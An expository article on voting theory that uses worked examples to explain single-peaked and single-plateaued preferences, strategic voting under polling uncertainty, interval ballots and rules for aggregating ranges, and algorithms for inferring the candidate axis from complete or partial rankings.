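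Equal rankings may fit well for reasons that have little to do with an axis. Szufa and colleagues explain that most rankings in that model start near the centre and work outwards, so they resemble variations on one central ranking, much as in the Mallows model. Real voters who broadly agree about which candidates are good would produce a similar pattern even with no left–right order in mind. The distance measure can't separate these explanations because it records how often each candidate takes each place, not which candidates the same voters rank together.

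Boehmer and Schaar (2022), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, gathered a much larger collection, of 7,582 elections, but few of them record people's opinions of candidates. In many, a "vote" is a ranking such as one week's tennis rankings, a day's most popular songs in one country, or the order of cities on one measure of quality of life.

A pollster with a real electorate can use earlier voters' answers instead of choosing between these models. Conitzer points out that learning some voters' preferences gives a better idea of which preferences to expect from the next. Suppose that, of 100 voters already questioned, 5 had their peak at A, 30 at B, 40 at C, 20 at D and 5 at E, and that half of C's supporters preferred B to D. If the next voter prefers B to D, the pollster can compare her with the 55 earlier voters who did too, and would put the probability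 that her first choice is A at 9 per cent, B at 55 per cent and C at 36 per cent.

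## How does the candidate order enter models of polls and strategic voting?

A strategic voter votes for someone other than her first choice because she expects a better winner that way. Under plurality, she needs to know roughly how many votes each candidate will get. *A Local-Dominance Theory of Voting Equilibria* (Meir, Lev and Rosenschein, 2014) gives an example in which 45 of 100 voters support A, 40 support B and 15 support C. A voter who ranks them C, B, A has little chance of making C win, but her vote might decide between A and B, so she does better to vote for B. Other voters' lower choices don't affect the count, so she can ignore them unless they lead those voters to switch too.

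The poll doesn't show which way C's other supporters will go, but the order of the candidates limits their options. As in an instant-runoff count, a voter with single-peaked preferences who gives up on her favourite moves to the nearest candidate on the left or right who still has a chance. The table shows what happens if all 15 of C's supporters switch and the poll recorded everyone's true first choice.

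| Order of candidates | Where C's supporters go | Result | Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | All to B | B wins by 55 to 45 | B |
| B, A, C | All to A | A wins by 60 to 40 | A |
| A, C, B | Some to A, some to B | B needs 11 of the 15 to win | C |

The same poll leads to different winners depending on the candidate order. In the last row, strategic voting also takes every vote away from the Condorcet winner.

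### How earlier models describe the voter's uncertainty

*A Theory of Voting Equilibria* (Myerson and Weber, 1993) models voters who consider how likely each pair of candidates is to be in contention for victory. A vote for B matters only if B is level with a rival or just behind. For each rival, the voter multiplies the chance of this by how much more she likes B than that rival, then adds up the results to get the value of the vote. Suppose she values C at 10, B at 7 and A at 0. If the chance of a tie between A and B is one in a thousand, and the chance of a tie between C and either of them is one in a million, a vote for B is worth about 0.007 and a vote for C about 0.00001.

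Myerson and Weber assume that ties between candidates with higher expected scores are far more likely than other ties, and that three-way ties are negligible (Durand, Macé and Núñez, 2019, *Analysis of Approval Voting in Poisson Games*). They don't calculate these chances from a poll.

In equilibrium, the voters' beliefs lead to a result that justifies them. Plurality can have several equilibria. If everyone expects a contest between A and C, B's supporters desert her and the expectation comes true, even if B is the median peak. Myerson and Weber also study candidates who choose their positions. They find that in three-candidate races plurality barely restricts where the winner stands, while approval voting leads to a winner at the voters' median.

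Meir and colleagues object that people are bad at estimating probabilities. In their model, a voter treats every result close enough to the poll as possible, without estimating how likely it is. She changes her vote only if the new vote is at least as good for her in all of these results and better in at least one, a condition called local dominance. If each score in the first example could be wrong by up to ten votes, A will get at least 35 and C at most 25. C can't win, but A and B could tie, so C's supporters should switch. If the scores could be wrong by up to 20 votes, C might win, so her supporters keep voting for her.

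Meir and colleagues also let voters change their votes repeatedly, one at a time, in response to the current scores. They prove that with n voters and m candidates, the switching stops after at most n(m − 1) changes if everyone starts with a truthful vote and allows for the same error. With 100 voters and three candidates, the limit is 200 changes. Meir (2014), in *Plurality Voting under Uncertainty*, proves that the switching also stops if voters allow for different errors and start from any votes, but does not give a limit on the number of changes.

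Neither proof needs the candidates to lie on an axis, but Meir and colleagues included single-peaked preferences in their simulations and found that more strategic voting tended to bring the plurality result closer to the median peak. The order A, C, B in the table is an exception.

A voter may also be unsure because she knows only part of other people's preferences. Conitzer, Walsh and Xia (2011), in *Dominating Manipulations in Voting with Partial Information*, assume that she knows how the others rank some pairs of candidates and treats every ranking consistent with those comparisons as possible. She votes strategically if doing so is never worse than voting truthfully and is better in at least one possible case.

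For plurality, a polynomial-time method lists each voter's possible first choices, then treats the votes as a flow from voters to candidates to check which scores are achievable. For the Borda count, the problem is NP-hard even if each ranking is missing at most four comparisons.

To add an axis to the plurality method, we only have to replace each voter's list of possible first choices with a list of her possible peaks. Once voters have declared some comparisons, the axis can remove candidates from these lists and so rule out some scores.

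### Imprecise ballots and belief functions

*An Enriched Model of Strategic Voting under Uncertainty* (Surugue and Destercke, 2026) combines these approaches. It starts from imprecise ballots, each of which is the set of candidates who might get a voter's single vote. Suppose five voters have the ballots {A}, {A}, {A, B, C}, {B} and {B, C}. A will get two or three votes, B one to three, and C none to two. The scores must add up to five, so the candidates can't all reach their maximum at once.

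A set doesn't show which of its members is more likely. Surugue and Destercke therefore allow weights on sets, using a tool called a belief function. The weights add up to one, and the weight on a set is not divided among its members. They give two limits for the probability of any event:

- The lower probability is the total weight of the sets in which the event is certain to happen.
- The upper probability is the total weight of the sets in which it could happen.

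Suppose a voter says she won't vote for C and is hesitating between A and B, but is more likely to choose A. Surugue and Destercke put a weight of 0.5 on {A} and 0.5 on {A, B}. The probability that she votes for A is then at least 0.5, and for B at most 0.5. They combine independent voters by multiplying the weights.

The same tool can describe doubts about a poll. Suppose a poll of 30 voters gives A 10 votes, B 9 and C 11. A voter might put a weight of 0.5 on the set of scores within one vote of the poll, 0.3 on the set within two and 0.2 on the set within three. The larger sets contain the smaller ones, so the true scores could be within one vote of the poll whichever set they are drawn from. The probability that they are within one vote is therefore between 0.5 and 1. If the voter instead puts the 0.3 on scores exactly two votes away and the 0.2 on scores exactly three away, this probability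 is exactly 0.5.

The earlier models are special cases. If one set has all the weight, the result is the kind of uncertainty that Meir and Conitzer and their colleagues study. If all the weight is on individual scores, the result is an ordinary probability distribution, as in Myerson and Weber's approach.

Belief functions can't express everything that a voter might say. With three candidates, "I am more likely to vote for A than for B" implies that B's probability is at most one half. A belief function can include that limit, but it can't also exclude the case where B and C each have probability one half and A has zero. Surugue and Destercke use general sets of probability distributions for such statements.

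### When does a voter switch?

Surugue and Destercke score a change of vote as +1 if it leads to a winner the voter likes better, −1 if it leads to one she likes less, and 0 if it makes no difference to her. With a belief function, the expected gain has a range. The lower end is the sum of the worst score in each set the function gives weight to, multiplied by that set's weight. The upper end uses the best score in each set instead.

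One of their examples has three voters and breaks ties alphabetically. Voter 1 ranks the candidates B, C, A and is thinking of switching from B to C. Voter 2 will vote for C. Voter 3 is the hesitating voter, with a weight of 0.5 on {A} and 0.5 on {A, B}.

If voter 3 votes for A, each candidate has one vote and A wins the tie. Voter 1 would gain 1 by switching, because C would then win. If voter 3 votes for B, B already has two votes, and voter 1 would lose 1 by switching, because C would replace their favourite as the winner. The gain from switching is always +1 for the set {A}, while for {A, B} it is −1 at worst and +1 at best. The expected gain is therefore between 0 and 1.

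Surugue and Destercke consider four criteria for deciding whether to switch:

| Criterion | The voter switches if |
|---|---|
| Pessimistic | The lower expected gain is at least 0 and the upper one is above 0 |
| Pignistic | The expected gain is above 0 when each set's weight is divided equally among the scores in it |
| Pessimistic–pignistic mixture | α × lower gain + (1 − α) × pignistic gain is above 0 |
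| Hurwicz | α × lower gain + (1 − α) × upper gain is above 0 |

The number α is between 0 and 1, and a higher value makes the voter more cautious. In the example, the pignistic gain is 0.5 because the two possible scores in the second set cancel out. Voter 1 switches under the pessimistic and pignistic criteria, and under the other two unless α is 1.

The pessimistic criterion is also easier to compute. Surugue and Destercke explain that the flow method from 2011 works for it as long as only a moderate number of sets have weight. The pignistic criterion may require going through every way of completing the ballots.

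### Does repeated voting settle down?

Surugue and Destercke then let voters respond to the latest scores again and again. Voting has reached an equilibrium when nobody sees a strict gain from changing her vote. They assume that each voter puts weights on sets of scores around the current one, and that the weights decrease with distance. They state two convergence theorems:

- Voting reaches an equilibrium if voters use the pessimistic criterion, or either mixture with α high enough. This holds for nested sets and for separate rings around the current score.
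- With nested sets and the Hurwicz criterion, it is enough that α is above one half.

The limit is one half because a set that contains both a possible gain and a possible loss contributes its weight times (1 − 2α) to the Hurwicz sum, which is negative if α is above one half. The total can then be positive only if some set contains a gain and no losses, which means that the switch meets Meir's condition of local dominance within that set. Surugue and Destercke then appeal to Meir's proof that such switches can't go on forever.

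This last step has a gap. Meir's proof requires that voters switch one at a time and that the limits on error apply to each candidate's score separately. Surugue and Destercke instead limit the total number of votes added or removed across all candidates, a case that Meir leaves open. The proof relies on every pair of possible winners being able to tie for first place, which a limit on the total doesn't guarantee. Suppose that four candidates have 10, 9, 7 and 6 votes and the total error is at most five. Any of them could win, but the last two couldn't tie for first, because that would take at least six changes. Meir and colleagues did prove convergence for a limit on the total, but for voters who all allow for the same error and start with truthful votes. Using separate limits for each candidate would avoid the problem.

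Surugue and Destercke also say that voters who use the pignistic criterion may cycle, but their example doesn't show this. It has ten voters and four candidates, and two of the voters keep switching back and forth. On a recount, the first switch improves the result in three of the possible scores and worsens it in three, so the voter has no reason to make it. The paper lists one of these scores as both better and worse. The second switch worsens the result in two cases and improves it in none. There may be another example that works.

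### A poll of 100 voters on a known axis

This theory does not require single-peaked preferences, but Surugue and Destercke use Black's assumption to show how someone might build imprecise ballots from a poll. In their example, five candidates stand in the order A, B, C, D, E, and a poll of 100 voters gives them 10, 30, 10, 30 and 20 votes. They suppose that each voter might instead vote for a neighbour of the candidate she named, so a vote for A becomes {A, B}, a vote for B becomes {A, B, C}, and so on.

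The resulting ranges are very wide. C could get 70 votes if all the supporters of B and D moved to her, or none if her own supporters left. Surugue and Destercke call this information "quite weak" and suggest putting some of the weight on the candidate each voter named. The last column of the table puts a weight of 0.8 on that candidate and 0.2 on the set that includes the neighbours.

| Candidate | Votes in the poll | Possible score if anyone may move one place | Expected score with a firm weight of 0.8 |
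|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0–40 | 8–16 |
| B | 30 | 0–50 | 24–34 |
| C | 10 | 0–70 | 8–22 |
| D | 30 | 0–60 | 24–36 |
| E | 20 | 0–50 | 16–26 |

The lower figure in the last column is 0.8 times the candidate's poll score. The upper figure is the lower figure plus 0.2 times her highest possible score. For C, these are 8 and 8 + 14 = 22.

The ranges for single candidates leave out some of what the ballots imply. For instance, A and B can't both get zero, because the ten voters who named A must vote for one of them. C could still win, even though her highest expected score is below the lowest for B or D. If voters are independent, the number who waver will vary, and C does well if many of B's and D's supporters waver and choose her. The upper probability that she at least ties for first place is about 26 per cent. The lower probability is zero, because waverers might never choose her. Without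 the firm weights, the limits would be zero and 100 per cent, so a strategic voter can learn something about C's chances from the weights.

Single-peakedness alone doesn't justify the assumption that voters move only one place. It implies that a voter's second choice is next to her first, so the assumption holds if everyone votes for her first or second choice. But a voter with the ranking B, C, D, E, A might vote for D if B and C have no chance.

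The assumption doesn't follow from the rule for possible peaks either. If a voter named B truthfully, B is her only possible peak. If she misreported her preference or later changed her mind, single-peakedness alone doesn't limit how far her actual vote can be from B, because it describes the shape of one ranking, not how a voter's ranking changes over time. Most people who waver may well do so between neighbouring candidates, but that claim needs separate evidence.

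Single-peakedness gives a better prediction of strategic switching when we assume that supporters of candidates with no chance of winning switch to the nearest candidate with a chance. Suppose the poll recorded true first choices and each score could be wrong by four votes. B and D will each get at least 26 votes and E at most 24, so only B and D can win. If everyone responds once to this poll, A's supporters move to B, E's supporters move to D, and C's supporters go to one or the other. B then gets 40 to 50 votes and D gets 50 to 60, so D is certain to at least tie, although B and D were level in the poll.

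In this case, no voter moves more than one place, but only because each trailing candidate is next to a leader. If only A and E had a chance, C's supporters would have to move two places, and ballots limited to neighbouring candidates would leave out their votes.

### Three voters and one incomplete ranking

Adding an axis has a larger effect in another of Surugue and Destercke's examples, which they present without one. This example also has three voters. Voter 1 ranks the candidates B, C, A, and voter 2 ranks them C, A, B. Voter 3 has said only that she prefers A to C.

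Without an axis, voter 3's first choice could be A or B, so her imprecise ballot is {A, B}. If everyone votes truthfully, either each candidate gets one vote, or B gets two and C gets one. Surugue and Destercke give all the weight to the set of these two results.

Now suppose the candidates stand in the order A, C, B. Voter 3 prefers A to C, so her peak must be A, the only candidate to the left of C. Her full ranking is therefore A, C, B, and each candidate is certain to get one vote.

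We can infer the order if we know that all three voters have single-peaked preferences on the same axis. Voter 1 ranks A last and voter 2 ranks B last, so C must be in the middle.

This changes what voter 1 should do. Switching from B to C still helps her if voter 3 votes for A and hurts her if voter 3 votes for B. The table compares her expected gain here and in the earlier example, where voter 3 had a weight of 0.5 on A alone.

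| What voter 1 knows about voter 3 | Lower gain | Pignistic gain | Upper gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers A to C, no axis | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Weight of 0.5 on {A} and 0.5 on {A, B} | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Prefers A to C, with the order A, C, B | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Without the axis, voter 1 keeps her vote for B under the pessimistic and pignistic criteria. Under the Hurwicz criterion, she switches only if α is below one half. With the axis, she is certain to gain by switching, so she switches under all four criteria.

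Extra information doesn't always encourage strategic voting. If it had shown that voter 3's first choice was B, voter 1 would have had no reason to switch. In this example, it rules out the only case in which switching would hurt her. After she switches, C has two votes and A has one. C is the median peak, and no voter can get a result she prefers by changing her vote.

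## What if a voter can name only a range of favourites?

A voter who writes "B, C or D" on a ballot may have one favourite that she hasn't worked out or won't reveal, or she may like all three equally. If she has one favourite, B, C and D are her possible peaks, and the pollster can ask more questions to narrow them down. If she likes all three equally, her answer is already complete.

The result can depend on whether a voter who names several candidates has one favourite among them or likes them all equally. Suppose there are three voters on the axis A, B, C. One names only A, one names all three candidates, and one names only C. If the second voter has a single favourite, it is the median peak and therefore the Condorcet winner, though the pollster doesn't know which candidate it is. If she likes all three equally, she has no preference in any two-way vote. The other two voters disagree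 about every pair, so every vote is a tie and there is no Condorcet winner, even though the pollster knows all three voters' preferences.

### Preferences with a flat top

Black's 1958 book covers voters with tied favourites, whose preference curves have a flat top. Such preferences are now called single-plateaued. *Single-Peaked Consistency for Weak Orders Is Easy* (2014) defines them by splitting the axis into three stretches. The voter's liking rises along the left stretch, stays at its highest level along the middle one and falls along the right one. Either outer stretch may be empty.

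The tied favourites form an unbroken run. If B and D were both favourites but C, which lies between them, were not, the curve would fall from B to C and rise again to D, giving it two peaks.

A weaker form of Black's median result still holds. *Modeling Single-Peakedness for Votes with Ties* (2016) reports that single-plateaued preferences guarantee a weak Condorcet winner, an alternative that may tie with others but loses to none. To find one, list both ends of every voter's plateau in axis order, counting a single favourite twice, and take the median. If the two middle entries differ, either will do. The proof is similar to Black's:

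1. Call the number of voters n and the chosen median M. At most n of the 2n ends are to the left of M.
2. Take a rival y to the left of M. Only voters whose whole plateau is to the left of M can prefer y. Voters whose whole plateau is at M or further right all prefer M.
3. Each voter who can prefer y has two ends to the left of M, and each voter whose plateau stretches from the left of M to M or beyond has one. Since these add up to at most n, the voters who can prefer y are no more numerous than those who are sure to prefer M.
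4. So y can't beat M, and the same argument works for a rival on the right.

This guarantee depends on there being no ties lower down on the same side of the plateau. Fitzsimmons and Lackner study a looser condition, which allows ties anywhere as long as some way of breaking them makes every ranking single-peaked on the same axis. They point out that majority preferences may then be inconsistent. Here is an example on the axis A, B, C:

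| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 2 | A, B, C |
| 1 | B, C, A |
| 2 | C, then A and B tied |

A beats B by two votes to one, B beats C by three to two, and C beats A by three to two. But if the last two voters do have a preference between A and B that the pollster hasn't learned, single-peakedness means their ranking must be C, B, A. B then beats both A and C by three to two.

A ballot paper that forces voters to break ties can also make flat-topped preferences appear not to fit the axis. A voter with three tied favourites B, C and D can put them in six orders, and the two that put C, the middle option, last are not single-peaked. Fitzsimmons and Lackner prove that every way of breaking the ties fits the axis only if preferences are single-plateaued and nobody has more than two tied favourites. Arrow's 1951 definition of single-peakedness differed slightly from Black's in that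 it allowed exactly these preferences.

### Choosing one winner from interval ballots

*Robust Voting Rules on the Interval Domain* (Lederer, 2025) studies elections in which each voter submits an interval, a set of one or more consecutive alternatives on a known axis. People choosing a time for a group dinner might prefer to name a range of times, and a voter facing a long list of candidates might want to support everyone on the left. Lederer treats the interval as the voter's tied favourites, but notes that it could also represent every alternative the voter finds good enough, or the ones that seem most promising to the voter before looking into them all.

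His "position-threshold rules" give each voter a score at each alternative x. The score is 1 if her whole interval is at x or to its left, and 0 if it is all to the right of x. If the interval includes x but extends further right, the score is a weight between 0 and 1 that the rule fixes in advance for x. The winner is the leftmost alternative at which the average score reaches a set threshold.

The table shows an election with five voters and five candidates. All the weights and thresholds are one half, so the winner is the leftmost candidate with a total of at least 2.5. The table omits E because its total is 5, since every interval ends at E or earlier.

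| Voter | Interval | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | A to C | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | B to E | 0 | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| 4 | C to D | 0 | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| 5 | D to E | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| Total | | 1½ | 2 | 3 | 4 |

C wins. The rule would elect B, the median of the left-hand ends, if the weights were 1, and D, the median of the right-hand ends, if they were 0.

Lederer proves that the position-threshold rules whose weights and thresholds fit together in a certain way are the only rules that meet five conditions. (It is enough that the weights never decrease from left to right.) The conditions are:

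- **Robustness:** If a voter drops the alternative at one end of her interval, the winner either stays the same or moves from that alternative to the new end of her interval.
- **Reinforcement:** If two separate groups of voters would elect the same alternative, they also elect it when they vote together.
- **Anonymity:** All voters count equally.
- **Unanimity:** If everybody names the same single alternative, it wins.
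- **Right-biased continuity:** A large enough group can outweigh a small one, except in some cases that depend on how the rule breaks ties.

Lederer recommends one of these rules, the endpoint-median rule, which uses one half throughout. It replaces each interval with its two ends and takes the median, choosing the left-hand one if there are two medians. It is the only position-threshold rule that always elects an alternative named alone by more than half the voters and always elects an alternative in everyone's interval when there is one. Taking the median of only the left-hand ends does not guarantee the second property. If two voters each name both A and B and a third names only B, it elects A, although only B is acceptable to all three.

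The proof above shows that the endpoint-median rule elects a weak Condorcet winner if preferences are single-plateaued. Lederer's assumption is weaker, since he also allows ties between alternatives on the same side of the plateau. In the earlier example with a majority cycle, the rule elects B, which loses to A.

Robustness also makes honest voting safe, but only if the candidates in each voter's interval are tied favourites. Suppose voter 2 in the table drops C and names only A and B. B's total rises to 2½, and B wins instead of C. She gains nothing from this if she likes A, B and C equally, but she does gain if B is her real favourite and she had listed A and C only as acceptable.

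### When the result is itself a range

Sometimes the group wants to choose a range, such as a forecast or the start and finish of a meeting. Yu (2026), in *Strategy-proof interval aggregation*, credits Block in 2010 and Farfel and Conitzer in 2011 with applying single-peaked preferences to this problem. Farfel and Conitzer gave the example of climatologists who each predict a range for the rise in temperature, and proposed taking the median of the lower ends and the median of the upper ends.

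For the five ballots in the table, this gives the range B to D. The same calculation gives the possible Condorcet winners when each voter has one unknown peak, but here the range is the group's decision.

Farfel and Conitzer proved that nobody can gain by misreporting her ideal range if preferences over ranges are single-peaked. This means that if each end of one range lies between the matching ends of a person's ideal range and some other range, she prefers the one in between. Suppose three people want a meeting at these times:

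| Person | Ideal start | Ideal finish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9:00 | 16:00 |
| 2 | 10:00 | 18:00 |
| 3 | 11:00 | 15:00 |
| Median | 10:00 | 16:00 |

Person 1 would like an earlier median start, but changing her report can only make it later. The median finish is already her ideal, so any change would make it worse. Whatever she reports, the result of an honest report lies between her ideal and the new result, so she prefers the honest one.

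The assumption that preferences are single-peaked matters. If person 1 mainly wants a seven-hour meeting, she can ask for a finish at 17:00 and get a meeting from 10:00 to 17:00. Her preferences are not single-peaked, because she prefers this meeting to one from 10:00 to 16:00, which is closer to her ideal at one end and no further from it at the other.

Two people may also gain by coordinating what they ask for. Suppose person 1 cares most about the start and person 2 about the finish. If person 2 asks to start at 9:00 and person 1 asks to finish at 17:00, the meeting runs from 9:00 to 17:00, and both may prefer that. Yu proves that a rule can prevent all such deals only if it fixes one end of the range in advance or responds to only one person.

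There is a strong case for the median of ranges if groups can't make deals. Yu shows that when the number of people is odd, it is the only rule that treats everyone equally, rewards honesty and always gives an outcome that can't be changed to help someone without hurting someone else. When the number is even, no rule does all three.

*The Limits of Tolerance* (2025) describes a wider family of rules, which take the p-th lowest of the lower ends and the q-th highest of the upper ends. If p and q are both 1, the result covers everyone's range, and the meeting runs from 9:00 to 18:00.

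### Voters who don't mind what happens

A voter who is indifferent among all the alternatives has a plateau that covers the whole axis. She has no effect on any two-way vote, so the median of the other voters' peaks still beats or ties every other alternative. She doesn't change the result of the endpoint-median rule either, because her interval adds one entry at each end of the list.

A voter with a range of favourites can still help someone else without making herself worse off. Suppose a group is choosing a level of spending from 0 to 100. Three voters have their peaks at 20, 50 and 90, and a fourth is indifferent between all the levels. The group chooses the median peak, or the lower of the two middle peaks if the number of peaks is even. If the fourth voter says she is indifferent, the group ignores her and the result is 50. If she pretends that her peak is 20, the result falls to 20,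 which is better for the voter who wants 20 and no worse for her.

De, Panda and Pramanik (2026), in *Single-Peaked Domain Augmented with Complete Indifference*, ask which rules rule out such favours. They assume that each voter either has single-peaked preferences or is indifferent among everything, and that every level can be chosen for some set of preferences. They require that no voter, and no pair of voters, can misreport in a way that helps at least one of them and hurts neither. With three or more voters, the only rules that qualify are "target rules with a default", which work as follows:

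- If the target, a level fixed in advance, is between the lowest and highest peaks, it wins.
- If it isn't, the peak nearest to it wins.
- If everybody is indifferent, a default level wins.

With a target of 40, the voters in the example get 40. The indifferent voter can't change this, because any peak she reports leaves one peak below 40 and another above it.

This protection can leave the result far from what most voters want. If one voter wants 20 and 99 want 90, the result is still 40. The condition excludes the median rule only because a pair's misreport counts even when one of them gains nothing and is just helping the other. If a misreport counts only when both gain, the median of the remaining peaks qualifies, but so do some much worse rules. In one example from De and colleagues, voter 1 gets her peak, but if she is indifferent, voter 2 may choose only between the two ends of the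 scale. The group can then end up at one end even if voter 2 wants the middle and everyone else is indifferent.

### Candidates whose positions are uncertain

Voters may know exactly what they want but not what a candidate would do in office. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Proportionality in Structured Committee Elections* (Avramidis, de Berg and Schmidt-Kraepelin, 2026) includes a model in which each candidate is a range of policies. Voters have single-peaked preferences over policies, possibly with ties, and cautiously judge each candidate by the worst policy in that candidate's range.

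Their preferences over candidates may then not be single-peaked on any axis. Suppose A will choose policy 10, B will choose 50 and C will choose 80, but D could choose anything from 40 to 60. Three voters judge policies by distance from their own positions:

| Voter's position | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 10 | A, B, D, C |
| 50 | B, D, C, A |
| 80 | C, B, D, A |

A voter's top two candidates must be neighbours on the axis, so B would have to be next to A, D and C, but a candidate can have at most two neighbours.

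D causes the problem because its range contains B's position. No cautious voter can like D better than B, and here every voter likes D less. Avramidis and colleagues say one candidate dominates another if every voter likes the first at least as much and some voter likes it more. They prove that preferences are single-peaked in any group of candidates in which no candidate dominates another.

The axis for such a group orders the candidates by the left-hand ends of their ranges. If one range contains another, every voter must like the two candidates equally, or one would dominate the other. If neither range contains the other, their right-hand ends are in the same order as their left-hand ends. For any three candidates ordered this way, each policy the middle one might choose lies between policies the outer two might choose. The middle candidate's worst policy can't be worse than the worst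 of theirs, so no voter ranks the middle candidate below both of the others.

Black's result therefore still holds if the number of voters is odd and nobody ranks two candidates equally. One undominated candidate beats all the other undominated candidates. It also beats the dominated ones, because for each of them there is an undominated candidate that every voter likes at least as much. In the example, B beats A and C by two votes to one and D by three to none.

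Avramidis and colleagues use the same property to elect committees partly by lottery. Their method gives a candidate a chance of a seat only if every candidate who dominates them is guaranteed one. Candidates whose seats depend on the lottery therefore cannot dominate one another, so voters' preferences among them are single-peaked.

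## What if the order of the candidates is itself unknown?

A pollster who doesn't know the axis can sometimes infer it from other voters' rankings. In the three-voter example of strategic voting above, two candidates each came last in some voter's ranking, so the third had to be in the middle. The same reasoning works with more candidates if the voters disagree enough.

### How much one ranking reveals

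Suppose the pollster knows one voter's full ranking and wants to list every order on which it is single-peaked. Her last choice must be at one end of the order. Her next-to-last choice must be at one end of the places that remain, and so on until only one place is left for her first choice. Each of the m − 1 candidates below her first choice can therefore go in either of two places, so any ranking of m candidates is single-peaked on 2^(m−1) orders. An order and its mirror image allow the same rankings, so we can count the two as one axis. With five candidates, a ranking is single-peaked on 8 of the 60 axes.

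Although this excludes most axes, it doesn't help the pollster infer another voter's first choice from a single comparison. If the next voter prefers x to y, the pollster can exclude a third candidate z as that voter's first choice only if y is between x and z on every axis that is still possible. But the known ranking shows only that the lowest-ranked of the three is not in the middle. Either of the other two could be, so on at least one possible axis y is not between x and z. The pollster can therefore exclude only y, as he could if he knew nothing about the axis.

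Further rankings can rule out more axes. The table shows which axes remain as the pollster learns three rankings in turn, and which first choices are then possible for a fourth voter who has said only that she prefers B to D.

| Rankings known | Axes that fit | Possible peaks of the fourth voter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | A, B, C, E |
| C, B, D, A, E | 8 | A, B, C, E |
| Also B, C, A, D, E | 4 | A, B, C, E |
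| Also E, D, C, B, A | 1 | A, B, C |

The first two voters both rank E last, so E is at one end. Both have B and C as their top two, so B and C are neighbours. The first voter ranks D third and the second ranks A third, so A and D must be on opposite sides of that pair. B and C can still be in either order, and E can be next to A or D, which makes four axes.

The third voter ranks A last, so A is at the other end from E. She also ranks B below both C and D, so B is not between them. Only the axis A, B, C, D, E is left, and the pollster can now exclude E as the fourth voter's first choice.

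The number of rankings matters less than how much they differ. Two exactly opposite rankings fix the axis, since it must match one of them, and the other is the same axis read in reverse. But Conitzer points out that if every voter has the same ranking, the pollster learns nothing more about the axis after the first voter.

### Finding the axis from full rankings

Elkind and colleagues credit the first general method to Bartholdi and Trick in 1986. It uses the fact that a voter's top candidates always form an unbroken stretch of the axis. The computer makes a table with a column for each candidate. For each voter, it adds a row for her first choice, another for her top two, another for her top three and so on. Each row has a 1 for every candidate in that group and a 0 for the rest. Some axis fits all the voters exactly when the columns can be ordered so that no row has a gap between its 1s.

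Computer scientists call this the consecutive ones problem, and fast methods for it already existed. One stores all the solutions in a compact form called a PQ-tree, even if there are too many to list. For the first two voters in the table, the tree would record that B and C can swap places, that the stretch from A to D can be reversed, and that E goes at one end.

Escoffier, Lang and Öztürk published a faster method in 2008, which fills in the axis from the outside. Elkind and colleagues give a version with these steps:

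1. Find every candidate whom at least one voter ranks last among those not yet placed. If there are three or more, no axis fits, because one of them would have to be between two others.
2. If there is only one, put that candidate in the leftmost free place and return to step 1. When there are two, put one at each end of the free places.
3. Call the innermost candidates placed so far L on the left and R on the right. Again find the candidates whom somebody ranks last among the rest, and stop if there are three or more. Take each such candidate x in turn, and look at the voters who prefer some other unplaced candidate to x.
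4. If one of these voters prefers L to x and x to R, put x next to R. Next to L, x would be between two candidates whom she prefers. In the same way, if one of them prefers R to x and x to L, put x next to L.
5. If nothing forces x to one side, either side will do, but two last-ranked candidates must take opposite sides. If the votes force x to both sides, or force two candidates to the same side, no axis fits. Otherwise, repeat from step 3.

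For the three voters in the table, the last choices are E and A, so A goes on the left and E on the right. Among B, C and D, the last choices are D and B. The second voter prefers A to D and D to E, so D goes next to E. The third voter prefers E to B and B to A, so B goes next to A. That leaves C in the middle. The running time is proportional to the number of voters times the number of candidates, which is about the time it takes to read the ballots.

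The American psychologist Clyde Coombs worked on a similar problem around 1950. He assumed Euclidean preferences, under which people rank items on a line from nearest to farthest from their own position. Folding the line at a person's position merges the items on both sides into a single sequence, which is her ranking. Coombs's method, called unfolding, uses many people's rankings to reconstruct the line.

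Unfolding can also show which gaps between candidates are wider. Suppose the order is A, B, C, D and a voter ranks them C, B, A, D. She is to the right of the midpoint of B and C but to the left of the midpoint of A and D, so the gap between C and D must be wider than the gap between A and B. Elkind and colleagues report that an algorithm can, in polynomial time, find positions on a line that fit everyone's rankings or show that none exist. With two or more dimensions, the problem becomes hard.

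### Finding the axis from incomplete rankings

A pollster who knows the axis can check each voter's declared comparisons separately, but otherwise he has to find one axis that fits everybody. Fitzsimmons and Lackner prove that deciding whether such an axis exists is NP-complete when voters can declare any comparisons they like, a result Lackner first published in 2014.

The proof starts from the betweenness problem, which was already known to be NP-complete. The problem asks whether one order can meet every condition in a list, such as "B must be between A and C". Fitzsimmons and Lackner replace each condition with two voters. One prefers both A and B to C, so C can't be in the middle. The other prefers both B and C to A, so A can't be in the middle, which leaves only B. An axis that fits all the voters exists exactly when some order meets all the conditions, so a fast way to find the axis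 would also solve the betweenness problem fast.

The problem is still NP-complete if one voter gives a full ranking. Call her first choice X. Every other candidate can still go on either side of X. Take any three of them and call them P, Q and R, from lowest to highest in her ranking. If all three were to the left of X, the order would have to be P, Q, R, X. A second voter who prefers P to Q and X to R rules this out, because her comparisons would form a u-valley. They also rule out the mirror image, so the three can't all be on the same side of X. With one such voter for each trio on a list, finding an order requires dividing the other candidates into two groups so that no listed trio stays together, which is another NP-complete problem.

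The problem is easy for several common kinds of ballot. The table shows how the running time grows with the number of voters, n, and the number of candidates, m, for the best method that Fitzsimmons and Lackner report.

| What each voter provides | In general | If at least one voter gives a full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Any comparisons | Hard | Hard |
| A ranking of some candidates, with ties allowed, and nothing about the rest | Hard | nm³ |
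| A ranking of all candidates, with ties allowed | nm² | nm |
| A ranking of her favourites, with everyone else tied below | nm² | nm |
| A full ranking | nm | nm |

A ranking with ties fits an axis if the ties can be broken to give a ranking that fits, and finding such an axis is again a consecutive ones problem. If a voter ranks B and C equal first, then A, then D and E equal last, B and C must be next to each other on the axis, and A, B and C must form an unbroken block. The order within a tied group doesn't matter.

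The computer can sometimes build the full ranking in the last column from several tied ballots if the ballots rank all the candidates. It looks for a voter with a single last choice, removes that candidate, and repeats this with the rest. If it can remove every candidate this way, the reverse order of removal can serve as the full ranking.

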